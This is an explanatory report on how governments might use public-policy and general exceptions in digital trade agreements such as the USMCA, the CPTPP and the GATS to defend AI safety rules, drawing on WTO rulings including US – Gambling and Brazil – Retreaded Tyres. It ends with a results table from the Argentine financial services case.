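# Public-policy exceptions in digital trade agreements as defences for AI rules

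## What digital trade agreements forbid and how a government can defend an AI rule

Digital trade agreements are treaties in which governments promise not to obstruct commerce that runs over the internet. Most are digital trade chapters within wider trade pacts, with rules on data flows, source code, digital products and similar matters; some stand alone. Examples include the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which binds Japan, Canada, Australia, the United Kingdom and several other countries, most of them on the Pacific, and the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which Canada calls CUSMA. The European Union has written digital rules into its trade agreements and has a separate digital agreement with Singapore. All of these agreements limit what a government may demand of foreign technology firms, and all contain exceptions that excuse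 some breaches on public-policy grounds.

Suppose Canada passes a law that bars companies from selling an advanced AI system until government inspectors have examined its source code. The law also requires developers to store their safety records on servers in Canada and keep an office there. An American developer refuses to open its code, and the United States takes up its complaint, arguing that Canada has broken the USMCA. Canada replies that it must inspect these systems to protect the public.

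The example reflects a real dispute. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused large AI companies of lobbying American negotiators to use the USMCA against regulators, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026). She wanted the agreement to give regulators access to key information about AI models even without a formal investigation. The USMCA does not require companies to disclose anything. It restricts what governments may demand, but leaves them some room when they are investigating. Reuters was therefore slightly inaccurate in describing the present agreement as requiring disclosure of model details only during government investigations.

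### The duties an AI rule may breach

The American complaint would start with the source-code rule. The digital trade chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* bars each party from requiring access to the source code of another party's software, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. This definition fits conventional programs better than model weights, the learned numerical parameters that determine how a trained AI model behaves. No panel has decided whether the definition covers weights.

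The duties on data apply to Canada's storage requirement. Governments may not prohibit or restrict cross-border transfers of information, including personal information, that a company covered by the chapter needs for its business. They also may not require such a company to use or locate servers in the country as a condition of doing business there. A law that requires a company to keep a copy of its data in the country can breach the server-location duty without restricting transfers, because the company can still send other copies abroad.

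The agreements also require equal treatment, with separate rules for products and services. A party to the USMCA may not treat a digital product from another party less favourably than other like digital products. Digital products include computer programs made for commercial sale that can be transmitted electronically, a definition that readily covers a downloadable AI application. A model that customers reach only through the developer's servers looks more like a service. The rules for services follow the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), an annex to the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*. Its national treatment article obliges each member, in the sectors where it has made commitments, to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than its own like ones. Even formally identical treatment counts as less favourable if it changes the conditions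 of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. A Canadian audit duty whose size threshold caught only American developers could be challenged on this ground. Canada could answer with a footnote to the same article, which says that members need not compensate suppliers for disadvantages inherent in being foreign.

A market access commitment is a promise not to cap the number of suppliers or the quantity of a service. A complete ban can count as a cap of zero, so a government that outlawed a whole class of AI service might breach such a commitment. A licence that any competent supplier can obtain is harder to describe as a cap. The services chapters of the CPTPP and the USMCA also forbid a government to require that foreign suppliers keep an office or be resident in the country to serve customers there from abroad. The hypothetical Canadian law imposes such a requirement.

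These duties overlap, so one AI law may face several claims at once. The USMCA's digital chapter confirms that a service delivered electronically is also subject to the chapters on investment, cross-border services and financial services, and the CPTPP has a matching clause (treaty text in Thư Viện Pháp Luật, *Hiệp định TPP*, 2015). The reach of the older services rules is less certain. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the GATS covers a policy aimed specifically at AI whenever it affects trade in services, but that negotiators drafted those rules in the early 1990s and much now depends on which service category an AI-powered service belongs to.

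### The order in which a panel reasons

A panel, the tribunal that first hears a trade dispute, would work through the Canadian case in steps. It would first ask whether the agreement covers the law. If so, it would decide whether the complainant (the government challenging the law) has shown a breach of a duty, and then whether a limit written into that duty permits what Canada did. It would consider the exceptions only after these steps. This order follows from how the treaties' provisions depend on one another, although no single article sets it out, and WTO panels have long reasoned in much the same order.

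In CPTPP disputes, the complainant must establish that the measure is inconsistent with the agreement, and a party that asserts an affirmative defence must establish that it applies, under the *Rules of Procedure Under Chapter 28 (Dispute Settlement)* published by Global Affairs Canada. The USMCA rules, published by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), divide the burden of proof in the same way and expressly require the respondent, the government defending its measure, to prove that an exception applies. Under both sets of rules, if the respondent does not take part, the complainant must still make a prima facie case, meaning evidence and argument sufficient to succeed if unanswered.

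Neither set of rules settles who must prove that a limit inside a duty applies. The United States would argue that the investigation clause in the source-code article is an exception, so Canada must prove that it applies. Canada would argue that the clause is part of the definition of the duty, and that the United States must therefore show that the inspections fall outside the clause. The wording gives some support to both readings, and the burden of proof could decide a case where there is little evidence about how inspectors use the code.

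A government needs an exception only if its rule breaches a duty in the agreement. Suppose Canada had instead required all developers, domestic and foreign, to report serious accidents to a regulator, without demanding code, local servers or a local office. The United States would struggle to identify a breached duty, and Canada would not have to prove that the reports were necessary or that no milder rule would work. This is the most secure position for a government drafting an AI law, because the complaining country bears the whole burden of proof.

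### Four ways out

**Scope exclusions** take a measure outside the chapter, so the question of breach does not arise. Digital trade chapters commonly exclude government procurement and information that a government holds or that others process on its behalf. The Pacific Alliance's agreement with Singapore, in the text from Acuerdos Comerciales del Perú, is typical. The GATS likewise exempts governments from its main non-discrimination and market access duties when they buy services for their own purposes and not for commercial resale. If the Canadian law applied only to AI systems that federal ministries buy, the digital chapter would not apply. Canada has publicly raised the idea of a "sovereign cloud" for government data that would rely on this exclusion, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*.

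The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours strong digital trade rules, objects to the breadth of the procurement carve-out. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (ITIF, 2026) points out that all three USMCA governments require some domestic data storage and can apply such requirements widely to activities involving public procurement, because the agreement does not clearly limit them to what is necessary and proportionate. That worry is fair for data storage, but the carve-out is less useful for defending AI rules, since most of the contested laws govern what companies sell to everyone, not just to governments. Governments also have lists of "non-conforming measures", which are laws and sectors they reserved when they joined. In the CPTPP, reservations made under the services and investment chapters also apply to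 the obligations on digital products, data transfers, servers and source code.

**Limits inside a duty** are narrower and more technical. The USMCA's source-code article does not stop a regulator or court from requiring a company to make code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided that safeguards protect the code against unauthorised disclosure. Canada would rely on the word "inspection", while the United States would argue that a standing demand to every developer before every sale is not "specific". The CPTPP's article has a different limit. According to the excerpt in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, a government may require a company to modify its source code so that the software complies with the law, as long as that law is consistent with the agreement.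 This helps a regulator that already knows what is wrong with a program more than one that wants to examine the code for problems.

**The legitimate public policy exception** applies to a single duty, usually the one on data transfers. It covers measures pursuing any "legitimate public policy objective", provided that they are not used for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism and, in most versions, restrict transfers no more than the objective requires. The versions collected in NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* differ most over who judges whether a restriction is needed. Under the digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan, the measure must actually be necessary, so a neutral reader decides whether it is. A footnote there also disqualifies any measure that treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if the difference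 harms a covered company's competitive position. In the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asia-Pacific pact, the exception covers a measure that the regulating government "considers necessary", and a footnote confirms that the decision belongs to that government. The exception would be of little use to Canada in the invented case, because the USMCA attaches one to its data-transfer duty but not to its source-code or server-location duties.

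**The general exceptions** are a closed list of policy grounds that can excuse a breach of many different duties. For digital trade, the CPTPP and the USMCA incorporate the exceptions in Article XIV of the GATS by reference. That article is modelled on Article XX of the GATT, the WTO's agreement on trade in goods, so disputes over physical products can matter to software. *General exceptions under the GATS* (Delimatsis and Gargne, 2020) explains that rulings on the services article are still few, so adjudicators borrow from the larger body of decisions on goods while allowing for differences between the two agreements.

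### The wording of GATS Article XIV

Three of the article's grounds bear on AI, and the rest concern tax. Paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". A footnote limits the public-order exception to cases of "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to one of society's fundamental interests. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (c) covers measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that do not themselves violate the GATS. Its examples include laws against deceptive and fraudulent practices, laws protecting individuals' privacy in the handling of personal data, and safety laws.

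Paragraph (c) mentions safety, but a government relying on it must identify a separate law or regulation, show that this law is itself consistent with the GATS, and show that the challenged measure is necessary to secure compliance with it. To defend its inspections on AI safety grounds, Canada would need to say which safety law they enforce, or else argue under paragraph (a) or (b). The list does not name fundamental rights, fair competition or scientific oversight, so a government with those aims must fit them under one of the listed grounds.

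All three paragraphs require a measure to be "necessary". WTO adjudicators interpret this by weighing the measure's aim, its contribution to that aim and its effect on trade, and then comparing it with less restrictive alternatives. If the measure passes, panels then consider whether it satisfies the article's opening clause, known as the chapeau. Under the chapeau in the WTO text, governments may not apply the measure in a way that produces "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where similar conditions exist, or use it as "a disguised restriction on trade in services". Because the chapeau concerns how a government applies its measure, a well-designed law can still fail at this stage, for instance if Canadian inspectors approved domestic developers with little scrutiny but delayed foreign ones for months.

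A separate GATS article on security allows a member to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations.

### Who can bring a case, and what losing costs

Only governments can bring these cases. The American developer cannot take Canada to a USMCA panel, and the dispute settlement chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* forbids each party to create a right to sue another party in its domestic courts for breaching the agreement. The CPTPP has the same prohibition, although its investment chapter does let some foreign investors start arbitration over investment protections. A company with a grievance has to persuade its own government to act, and governments drop or trade away complaints for reasons unrelated to legal merit.

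The process starts with consultations. The CPTPP, which took most of its text from the earlier Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), lets a party request them over a proposed measure, but a panel may review only an existing one, according to the disputes chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. A trading partner can raise an AI bill with the government concerned while parliament is still debating it. If consultations don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant may have a three-member panel set up. The panel presents an initial report within 150 days of the appointment of its last member, and normally a final report within 30 days after that.

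A panel cannot strike down a law. If the respondent loses under the CPTPP, it must remove the inconsistency "whenever possible", and it normally has up to 15 months to do so. After that, the parties negotiate compensation. If they cannot agree, the complainant may suspend trade benefits of equivalent effect, preferably in the same field, for example by restoring tariffs or withdrawing market access for services. The respondent can delay the suspension for up to 12 months by paying half the value of those benefits, or another amount the parties agree on. On this timetable, an AI law could stand for about two years after the first complaint before its government faced any financial or trade consequences.

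The USMCA process is quicker and looser. After the final report, the parties have 45 days to agree on a resolution, which may be repeal, compensation or some other remedy. If they fail, the complainant may suspend equivalent benefits, which could happen within a year of the dispute's start if everyone kept to the deadlines. Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* describes the panels' findings as nonbinding recommendations. This is accurate in that no panel can compel a legislature, but it understates what a losing government faces, because an adverse finding entitles the other side to retaliate. The government can still keep its law if it is willing to accept the retaliation.

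### Why WTO rulings still count

The GATS also binds Canada and the United States, so the United States could take a complaint about services to the WTO. When a dispute arises under more than one treaty, both regional agreements let the complainant choose the forum, and that choice excludes the others. But the WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since the end of 2019, so a government that loses before a WTO panel can keep the ruling from taking legal effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Vidigal's *Regional Trade Adjudication and the Rise of Sustainability Disputes* links this to a revival of regional litigation. It counts seventeen occasions since 2018 on which states publicly invoked the dispute procedures of regional agreements, resulting in four panel reports. A fix does not look close, as a two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without any concrete decision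 on proposed reforms, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Regional panels have no appeal stage and few precedents of their own. They look to WTO rulings because their treaties reuse WTO wording. For any WTO provision that the CPTPP incorporates, a panel "shall also consider" relevant interpretations in reports that WTO members have adopted, though it need not follow them. This duty does not cover reports stuck on appeal to the WTO's vacant Appellate Body, because they have not been adopted. It also does not apply to the legitimate public policy exception, which repeats the chapeau's language about arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination but is not an incorporated WTO provision. A panel would consult the WTO cases on that phrase only because they are persuasive. The USMCA has no equivalent instruction. Its panels must apply the customary rules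 of treaty interpretation, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. A panel reading an article copied from the GATS would very probably still want to know how others had interpreted it.

Governments dispute how much weight an earlier ruling deserves. In the first CPTPP case, over Canada's dairy import quotas, New Zealand called an earlier USMCA panel ruling on nearly identical wording "highly pertinent", while Canada dismissed it as irrelevant and flawed (IELP Blog, *The First CPTPP Panel Report*, 2023). But as of October 2026 there was no known panel report interpreting a digital trade chapter, so any verdict on an AI law under these agreements is a prediction based on the treaty texts and on WTO rulings about other subjects.

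## The online gambling case: how the necessity test works

Much of the present necessity test comes from a dispute about internet betting, which trade lawyers call US – Gambling. In March 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state with an online gambling industry, complained to the WTO that American law shut its companies out of the United States. A panel ruled for Antigua in November 2004. Both governments appealed, and the Appellate Body issued its report the following April (WTO, *United States*, 2005). It was the first appeal on the general exceptions in the GATS and, according to Marwell's *Trade and Morality* (2006), the first to interpret the words "public morals".

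### Three statutes and a quota of zero

Antigua first challenged a "total prohibition" on gambling services from abroad, which it said arose from federal and state laws taken together. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Antigua could not challenge this combined effect as a measure in its own right. It also set aside the panel's findings on state laws, because Antigua had not made a prima facie case against any of the eight the panel examined. A complainant in an AI case would likewise have to name particular laws and show what each one does.

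Three federal criminal statutes remained, none of which singles out foreign companies. The Wire Act punishes betting businesses that use wire communications to send bets on sporting events or contests across state or national borders. The Travel Act applies to people who use the mail, or other facilities of interstate or foreign commerce, to run an unlawful gambling business. The Illegal Gambling Business Act covers a business that breaks state gambling law, involves five or more people, and either operates for more than thirty days or takes in $2,000 in a day.

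Each WTO member has a schedule, a list of the service sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers and the limits it has kept. The United States had written "None" next to "other recreational services (except sporting)", meaning that it kept no market access limits on those services when supplied from abroad. It argued that "sporting" included gambling, so it had never opened gambling to foreign suppliers. The Appellate Body disagreed and held that the entry covered gambling and betting.

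It was less obvious that a criminal ban limits the number of suppliers. The GATS forbids such limits "in the form of numerical quotas", and the American statutes set no quota. The Appellate Body reasoned that the provision covers quantitative limits, however they are worded, and that zero is a quantity. Guidelines from the 1993 negotiations supported this reading by giving a nationality requirement for suppliers as an example of a measure "equivalent to zero quota". The panel had added that any other reading would be absurd, because a law could then prohibit all foreign services without breaking the rule, as long as it contained no number. The Appellate Body reached the same result under a neighbouring provision on the total quantity of services. It also upheld the panel's view that prohibiting even one means of delivery, such as the internet, amounts to a quota of zero.

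This reading catches many rules not ordinarily called quotas. A commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) noted that even a requirement to supply gambling face to face is a quantitative restriction, because it keeps out online suppliers. *Comment*, an analysis for a project on WTO case law, warned that governments might become very reluctant to make market access commitments in future. The Appellate Body declined to draw a general line between quantitative limits and rules about quality. A country that had fully opened its market for tutoring and then outlawed online AI tutors would probably be setting a quota of zero. If it only required AI tutors to pass a safety test, a complainant would have a much weaker claim under this article.

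### Public morals and public order

Since the statutes breached the market access commitment, the United States needed an exception. It relied mainly on the public morals and public order ground in paragraph (a) of GATS Article XIV. The panel defined public morals as the "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation upholds, or that someone upholds for it. It defined public order as protecting a society's "fundamental interests", which a panel can identify from that society's laws and policies. Both definitions leave a government considerable room to say what its society values.

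The panel then asked what the three statutes were for. It relied on congressional reports and testimony about money laundering, organised crime, fraud, underage gambling and pathological gambling. It concluded that these concerns fell within public morals, public order or both, without assigning each concern to one of the two.

Antigua argued on appeal that the panel had not checked whether the American concerns met the public order footnote's standard of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat". According to the WTO report, the Appellate Body found that the panel did not have to make a separate finding because it had built the footnote into its definition of public order. This makes the footnote easier to satisfy than its wording suggests, at least for familiar threats such as fraud and money laundering. An untested theory about how an AI system might disrupt society would probably attract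 closer scrutiny.

The text of the footnote limits only the public order ground, so a government that can describe its aim as protecting public morals has a reason to do so. A rule against chatbots that draw children into gambling could plausibly rest on either ground. Governments have less choice for physical products, because the matching GATT paragraph mentions public morals but not public order.

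### Weighing the aim, the contribution and the restriction

The Appellate Body described necessity as an objective standard that a panel must assess independently. Statutes, legislative history and official statements all count as evidence, but a government's own claim that its law is necessary is not enough to prove it. The Appellate Body took its method from a 2001 ruling on Korean beef, which placed the word "necessary" on a scale from measures that merely contribute to their aim to measures that are indispensable. A necessary measure does not have to be indispensable, but it must be much closer to the indispensable end of the scale.

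A panel first considers how important the measure's aim is, because the more important the aim, the more readily it will accept a strict measure. In US – Gambling, the panel found that the statutes protected interests that were "vital and important in the highest degree", a description the Appellate Body had earlier used for protecting human life from a deadly health risk.

The next step is to assess how much the measure contributes to that aim. The United States produced evidence connecting remote gambling with money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and underage gambling. It had no concrete evidence that remote gambling was particularly vulnerable to organised crime, and the panel did not accept that link. The Appellate Body agreed that an outright prohibition on remote supply "must contribute" to addressing the other concerns. It did not ask for figures on how much fraud the statutes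 had prevented.

The panel then considered how far the measure restricted trade. The ban restricted it severely, but the panel gave this factor little weight because of the particular dangers of remote gambling. Operators could enter the market cheaply and handle a large volume of fast, international and nearly anonymous transactions, while customers gambled alone and unobserved.

Antigua complained that the panel had not analysed Antiguan gambling companies. The Appellate Body saw no need for this, because the American concerns related to remote supply from anywhere and the statutes did not distinguish by origin. By the same reasoning, a government with an AI safety rule that applies to everyone should not have to prove that the complainant's developers are dangerous. If the rule covered only foreign systems, the government would have to explain why foreign origin mattered.

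Scholars have questioned whether this method is coherent. *Comment* observed an apparent contradiction in the approach to necessity since the beef ruling. One evident tension is that weighing an aim against the harm to trade suggests that a panel may find the aim does not justify the harm, yet the Appellate Body also insists that governments may choose their own level of protection. US – Gambling did not require a choice between these ideas, because the panel had accepted nearly everything the United States argued about the importance of the statutes and the remaining dispute was over alternatives.

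### Who must propose an alternative, and who must answer it

Even a measure that survives this weighing is unnecessary if a reasonably available alternative exists. The alternative must restrict trade less and still let the respondent reach its chosen level of protection. An alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical, if the respondent is incapable of adopting it, or if it would impose an undue burden, such as prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties.

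The Appellate Body divided the work of proof between the two sides:

- The respondent must first present enough evidence on the aim, the contribution and the restriction of trade to make a prima facie case that its measure is necessary. It does not have to list every milder measure and explain why each would fail.
- The complainant may then propose a particular alternative that it thinks the respondent should have used.
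- The respondent must show why that alternative is not reasonably available or would not achieve its chosen level of protection. If it succeeds, the measure counts as necessary.

The panel believed that a government must explore and exhaust every WTO-compatible alternative before adopting a restrictive measure. It found that the United States had refused Antigua's offer to negotiate and had therefore failed to prove necessity. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because necessity depends on what the measure does and what could replace it. Consultations "are by definition a process, the results of which are uncertain", so a panel cannot compare them with a law whose features are known.

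This reasoning protects governments that regulate AI before any international standard exists. A complainant could not defeat their rules merely by arguing that they should have kept negotiating over a common standard. But it could point to an agreement already in force under which two countries accept each other's test results, because a panel could compare what that agreement achieves with what the challenged rule achieves.

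After rejecting consultations as an alternative, the Appellate Body found the statutes necessary because the United States had made its prima facie case and Antigua had identified no other reasonably available alternative. Antigua argued that it had not had a proper chance to respond, since the United States had raised its exceptions defence only in its second written submission, filed on the same day as Antigua's. The Appellate Body noted that Antigua had answered the defence at a later hearing and had not objected to the panel about the timing.

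A complainant can look for alternatives in the respondent's own laws. In the Korean beef case, the Appellate Body reasoned that a government's use of milder rules to control similar misconduct elsewhere suggests that an alternative may be available. Antigua wanted the panel to consider the gambling industry as a whole, but the panel accepted that remote gambling posed special risks and might need different treatment. A government that regulates AI more strictly than ordinary software would need similar evidence of what makes AI different.

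### The horse-racing problem

The United States still had to satisfy the chapeau, which the next section explains. It argued that its statutes did not discriminate because they banned remote gambling by domestic and foreign companies alike. Antigua replied with two kinds of evidence.

Antigua first named four American companies that took remote bets and, it said, had escaped prosecution, while an Antiguan operator had been convicted. The panel thought this left open whether the United States enforced its laws equally, and counted that against the United States. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because a handful of cases proves little without evidence of how many suppliers there are, how the authorities usually act and why they did not prosecute particular companies.

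Antigua's other evidence was the text of the US Interstate Horseracing Act. The Act refers to bets placed "via telephone or other electronic media" where the states involved allow them, and it appeared to permit domestic companies to take such bets. The United States answered that a civil statute could not repeal criminal laws by implication, so the Wire Act and the other two statutes still applied. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body let its conclusion stand.

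The statutes failed the chapeau only because the United States, which bore the burden of proof, had not shown that its law prohibited domestic remote betting on horse races. The Appellate Body did not find that the law allowed such betting. The United States could also have argued that any difference in treatment was justified, but it argued only that there was none. The WTO findings were that the statutes were necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order, but that the defence was incomplete.

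The dispute continued after the ruling. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the two governments told the WTO in May 2006 that they disagreed over whether the United States had complied. The timeline in WTO Center's *United States — Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* shows that a compliance panel reported in March 2007 and an arbitration decision followed that December.

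### Brazil's tyres: material contribution and reasoned projections

It seemed almost self-evident to the Appellate Body that the gambling statutes contributed to their aims. Two years later, in Brazil – Retreaded Tyres, it had to decide how much a measure must contribute when its benefits are indirect and may take years to appear.

A retreaded tyre is a used tyre with a new outer layer. It wears out sooner than a new one, and discarded tyres catch fire and collect water in which mosquitoes carrying dengue and malaria can breed. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres to reduce this waste. It also banned used tyres and fined people who imported, sold or stored imported retreads, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS332*. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, brought a complaint, and Brazil relied on the GATT's exception for protecting life and health.

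According to the WTO report on the case, an import ban restricts trade so severely that a panel will find it hard to call the ban necessary unless it is apt to make a material contribution to its aim. Brazil had argued that even a marginal contribution should be enough because its goal was to reduce the risks as far as possible. The Appellate Body rejected that argument, so an ambitious goal does not justify a measure that contributes little to it.

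But Brazil did not have to quantify the contribution. The European Communities wanted the panel to calculate how many waste tyres the ban would prevent. The Appellate Body held that a panel may judge a contribution in quantitative or qualitative terms, and that a government may rely on expected effects as well as past ones. To show expected effects, it can offer numerical projections, or reasoning from hypotheses that have been "tested and supported by sufficient evidence". The Appellate Body had in mind problems such as climate change, where a policy's effects become clear only with time and are hard to separate from those of other policies.

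Brazil argued that drivers who could not buy imported retreads would buy new tyres or Brazilian retreads instead. New tyres last longer, and retreading a tyre already in Brazil extends its use. Brazil would therefore produce less waste, and people would face less risk from mosquitoes and fires. The panel checked the doubtful steps in this argument, including whether Brazilian tyres were good enough to retread and whether local firms had the capacity to retread them. The Appellate Body accepted this reasoning, although it said that numerical estimates would have been very useful.

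This part of the ruling matters for AI rules aimed at harms that have not yet happened. A regulator could defend an inspection duty before any harm occurs, but it would have to explain how inspection makes systems safer and produce evidence for each step in that explanation. The argument would fail at the first step if, for example, nobody had tested whether inspectors can find dangerous faults.

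The European Communities proposed better enforcement of the ban on used tyres and of existing collection schemes as alternatives, but Brazil was already using those measures alongside the import ban. The Appellate Body treated the measures and the import ban as parts of one policy, since dropping one part would weaken the whole. Among the other proposals, landfill, stockpiling and incineration carried health risks of their own, and recycling was costly and could deal with only a limited number of tyres. Whether an alternative is available also depends on a country's resources, since one that requires advanced technology or large sums may be available to one government but not to another.

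Brazil had proved that its import ban was necessary, but it still lost because it let in some retreaded tyres from its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc. Uruguay had won a case against the ban before a MERCOSUR tribunal, and Brazil complied by exempting those countries. The panel thought the exemption harmless while the volume of imports remained small, but the Appellate Body disagreed. It looked for a reason connected with the aim of the ban, and found that obeying the tribunal had nothing to do with reducing tyre waste and even worked slightly against it. It also observed that Brazil could have raised a health defence before the MERCOSUR tribunal but had not done so. For the same reason, the Appellate Body ruled against Brazil over court orders that let Brazilian companies import used tyres for retreading, as these also had nothing to do with reducing tyre waste.

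A government might make a similar mistake if it exempted AI developers from safety tests because their home countries had a trade pact with it. If it exempted them because their home regulators had already done equivalent tests, it would at least have a reason connected with safety.

### China's import rules: the state can do the checking

Neither Antigua nor the European Communities found an alternative that worked, but the United States did in China – Publications and Audiovisual Products, decided by the Appellate Body in 2009 (WTO, *China*, 2009). American companies wanted the right to import and distribute books, periodicals, DVDs, sound recordings and cinema films in China on non-discriminatory terms, as *Trading Cultures* (Conconi and Pauwelyn, 2011) explains.

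China reserved much of this importing for state-owned companies and excluded businesses with foreign investment. It defended these limits under the GATT's public morals exception. It argued that the government had to control who became an importer because importers had to screen foreign works for prohibited content. The United States proposed that the Chinese government review the content itself and let other companies import whatever passed.

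The Appellate Body accepted this as a reasonably available alternative. China could keep its chosen standard of content control without restricting import rights to selected companies. China objected that the work would burden the state excessively, but it did not give adequate evidence of the costs. After WTO members adopted the ruling in January 2010, Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report On US China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010) said China was expected to let foreign distributors import without having to use state-owned channels.

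Under the ruling, rules that examine a product are easier to defend than rules that restrict who may supply it. If a government allowed only domestic companies to offer an AI service because it trusted them to screen out harmful output, it would face the same answer, that officials could test every system and admit any supplier whose system passes. Government inspection would be the less restrictive alternative in that case, but in others it will be the measure under challenge.

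### A worked example

Suppose Canada requires developers of AI services that recommend medicine doses to install a copy of each system in a government laboratory in Ottawa. Inspectors test it there for six weeks before the developer may offer it to patients. An American company runs its service from California and does not want to hand over a copy. Assume that a panel has found that the requirement breaches one of Canada's trade duties, and that Canada relies on the exception for protecting human life or health.

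Canada's aim is to stop patients from receiving dangerous doses. A panel would almost certainly place this among the most important interests a government can protect.

Canada shows that in a trial of forty systems, inspectors found serious dosing errors in six, and the developers corrected them all before release. This is direct evidence of a material contribution. Without a trial, Canada could rely on projections, but it would need evidence that laboratory tests reveal such errors, that developers can correct them, and that the errors would otherwise harm patients.

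The rule restricts trade because developers must wait six weeks, pay for the installation and trust the government with a valuable copy of their product. This burden is lighter than a ban because any system that passes may go on sale. A panel would probably reach a preliminary conclusion that the rule is necessary.

The United States now proposes two alternatives. One is self-certification, in which each developer would run its own safety tests and publish the results. Canada replies that the developers of all six faulty systems had done this and missed the errors. Self-certification would restrict trade less, but it would not give patients the protection Canada has chosen, so it fails as an alternative.

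The other proposal is remote inspection. The same Canadian officials would run the same tests for the same six weeks, but through a secure connection to the developer's own servers. Canada cannot dismiss this proposal by arguing that it would still be negotiating the details with the United States, because the proposal is a specific procedure that a panel can compare with the present rule. To reject it, Canada would need figures showing that the cost of a secure connection was prohibitive, or evidence of a serious technical problem.

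Canada's best objection is that a developer could show inspectors one version of the system and sell patients another. If Canada proved that remote inspectors could not detect such a switch, the laboratory rule would probably survive. But if the United States showed that Canadian officials already inspect hospital software remotely and can reliably check which version is running, Canada would probably lose on necessity. It could keep its six-week inspection and its safety standard, but not the requirement to install a copy in Ottawa.

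## The Argentine financial services case: enforcing domestic law without unjustified discrimination

A government that cannot defend its AI rule on grounds of public morals, public order or health can invoke paragraph (c) of GATS Article XIV, which excuses measures necessary to secure compliance with domestic laws. The paragraph lists fraud, privacy and safety laws only as examples, so a government may also rely on other laws, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring.

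*Argentina – Financial Services* (2016), a WTO Appellate Body ruling about tax havens, explains how the paragraph works. Argentina had sorted countries by whether they cooperated on tax transparency and applied tougher rules to dealings with those that did not. Panama, then on the non-cooperative list, challenged eight of these rules. One taxed certain payments to lenders in listed countries as if they were entirely profit. Another presumed that money arriving from those countries was unexplained income until the taxpayer proved otherwise, and a third required closer checks on companies from those countries before they could register a branch in Buenos Aires.

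Argentina defended six of the eight rules under paragraph (c). For the other two, on reinsurance and access to its capital market, it relied on a separate exception for prudential regulation of financial services. The panel rejected that defence because it found no rational connection between the two rules and the prudential reasons Argentina gave.

### What Argentina had to prove

Argentina had to identify laws that were consistent with the treaty, show that it had designed its measures to enforce those laws, and prove that the measures were necessary under the same weighing test as in the gambling case.

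The Appellate Body held that a measure must secure compliance with "specific rules, obligations, or requirements", not just a general policy aim. Panama argued that the panel had asked only whether the tax measures served the broad objectives of Argentine tax law. The Appellate Body had reservations about the panel's method but found that the panel had also examined particular provisions. Two articles of the Gains Tax Law set out who owes the tax and which earnings count as Argentine, and the measures helped officials establish the tax base under those articles. Argentina had also cited other laws, but a respondent needs to succeed on only one.

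The law must also be domestic. In a dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the Appellate Body held that the matching GATT paragraph does not cover obligations under international agreements, according to *Justifiable Reasons*, a survey by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). India faced the same problem when it cited climate agreements and declarations to defend local-content rules for solar power, as Rangel (2022) describes in *WTO General Exceptions*, a study for Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of WTO rules. A government that wanted its audits to enforce an international declaration on AI safety would first have to write the relevant duties into its own law.

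The requirement that the law be consistent with the treaty is easier to meet than it looks, because panels presume that a member's laws are consistent until someone proves otherwise. Five of Argentina's six measures were provisions of the same instruments it said it was enforcing. The panel accepted this, reasoning that a breach in one provision does not invalidate the rest. Panama did not appeal the point, but the Appellate Body warned that in some circumstances an inconsistent provision could make the whole instrument inconsistent. The presumption does not help a government whose underlying law has already been found inconsistent. Brazil could not use this ground to excuse its fines on imported retreaded tyres, because they enforced an import ban that itself broke the GATT.

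A measure can have the required link to a domestic law without guaranteeing compliance with it. The defence fails at this step if the measure's design shows that it cannot secure compliance. The panel also counted deterrence in Argentina's favour, since the existence of the rules might dissuade taxpayers from fraud.

On necessity, Panama objected that four of the tax measures affected honest transactions as well as fraudulent ones. The panel answered that officials could not tell the two apart without examining them, and the Appellate Body agreed. None of the measures was a ban, and Panama had not proposed a specific alternative. But the Appellate Body cautioned that a panel must do more than find that a measure "contributes to" its aim. The panel must assess how much the measure contributes and how far it restricts trade in order to weigh one against the other.

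### Which parts of the defence succeeded

The panel's conclusions, published by the WTO, and the appeal report give this result for the six measures:

| Question | Panel, 2015 | Appellate Body, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Argentina treat like services and suppliers from some countries less favourably? | Yes | Reversed, because the panel had erred in finding them "like" |
| Did it design the measures to enforce valid domestic laws? | Yes | Panama showed no error |
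| Were the measures necessary for that purpose? | Yes | Panama showed no error |
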